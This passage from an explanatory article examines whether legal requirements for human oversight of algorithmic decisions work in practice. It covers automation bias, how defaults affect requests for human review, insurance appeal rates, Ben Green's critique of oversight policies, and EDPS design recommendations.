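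*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise argues that traditional methods of testing compliance do not easily cover effective oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works without learning whether anybody would press it at the right time. A seeded-error test would be more informative. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

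### Who asks for a person

Laws that offer human review on request depend on people requesting it. In Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch describe an online experiment that tested how a default affects whether people choose a human or an algorithm. About 4,000 people each imagined one of four situations: a chance to win a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan application, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The survey randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the initial decision-maker. It then gave them information about both, including cost, speed and accuracy, and asked whether they wanted to switch.

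| Initial decision-maker | Chose the human | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 58% | 42% |
| Algorithm | 38% | 62% |

Starting with a human therefore raised the share of people who chose a human by 20 percentage points. This is a little smaller than the gaps between opt-in and opt-out wording in the large medical trials. The default mattered less when people had a good reason to switch. Among those who started with an error-prone human and could switch to a more accurate algorithm, 72% did.

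Price and speed also affected people's choices. When the algorithm offered a better price, 61% chose it, compared with 43% when the price was the same. When it was faster, 57% chose it, compared with 48% when both were equally fast. A company could therefore reduce requests for human review by charging for it or making people wait, without removing the right to it. The stakes had a more modest effect: 56% wanted a human to decide the traffic fine, while 56% preferred the algorithm for the gift card.

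In practice, probably far fewer people would ask for human review than the 38% who switched from an algorithm to a human in the survey. The survey offered everyone the choice, explained the alternatives and made switching easy. Respondents also chose before any decision was made, whereas most legal rights to human intervention apply afterwards. Someone who has just been refused a loan might be more motivated to ask, but may not know that software made the decision or how to challenge it.

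There seem to be no official counts of how often people use their right to human intervention under the GDPR or the UK Act. American health insurance provides a rough comparison, although insurers' denials are not always automated. The health policy organisation KFF analysed figures that insurers selling plans through the federal marketplace must report to the government. In 2023, customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, which shows that opt-in review can leave almost every denial unexamined. Insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. As with appeals to social media platforms, the reversals do not show how many of the other denials were wrong.

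The experiment did not record errors, so it cannot show whether the people who chose a human were the ones who most needed one. A right to request review is a poor safeguard against errors that people benefit from or do not notice in time. Nobody will ask for a review of a loan they should not have got, or of a refund wrongly paid to them. A woman whose risk of violence the police have underestimated may not discover the mistake until she is attacked.

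### Can better duties make oversight work?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that most of them expect. In his view, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and show that any proposed oversight works before they deploy it, and he wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan.

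A simple calculation shows when his concern would outweigh the benefit of review. Suppose that an agency would accept a 1% error rate from unsupervised software but a higher rate if staff check the results. If the staff catch a share *C* of the errors and don't spoil any correct decisions, fewer errors get through only if

new error rate < 1% ÷ (1 − *C*).

If reviewers caught 14% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the software's error rate could rise to only 1.16% before the agency did worse than with no review. If they caught 76%, as Hossain's volunteers did with the most helpful prompts, it could rise to about 4.2%. Oversight is therefore dangerous mainly when organisations greatly overestimate how well it works. Nobody has measured how much the prospect of human review changes which systems governments buy.

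The EDPS is more hopeful that oversight can be designed well. In its briefing, it says that overseers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the job. It recommends enough time per case, practice with examples of the system's failures, and audits of how much staff depend on its output. For important decisions, two people could judge the case without knowing each other's answer. Some of these proposals have experimental support, since better information raised the catch rate in Hossain's study. Others have less support. For example, asking doctors to judge heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did not protect them when the AI failed.

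Fitting intentions may be the hardest condition to meet. The EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending who received recommendations from either an AI designed to reduce bias or one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Training them to notice biased outputs would help little if they believed their employer wanted those outputs.

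Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, shares much of Green's worry. American states including Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public-sector AI that include human review among the safeguards. Spatola warns that lawmakers may assume a person is exercising judgement just because that person is present. In his own research, assistance that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time, and they later missed even obvious errors. He does not reject oversight duties, but he wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use and to make sure that staff can override the system in practice.

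Defenders of oversight can reply to Green that the alternative may be worse. If an agency drops the duty of human review but keeps the software, nobody checks the decisions. If it drops the software, people decide alone, and Bambauer and Risch point out in the Brookings article that human decision-makers can also be biased, opaque and arbitrary. Green would answer that the agency should have to make this comparison openly, with evidence, instead of assuming that adding a reviewer is enough.

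Like Green, the EDPS warns that relying only on human operators can legitimise defective systems, and it supports public evaluation and approval before deployment. It wants lawmakers to ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of assigning people to supervise them. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Under Green's approach, an agency could not use its human reviewers to justify a system unless it had evidence that they catch errors. The EDPS calls for standards to measure how well oversight works, but many organisations would be running their systems before those standards were finished.
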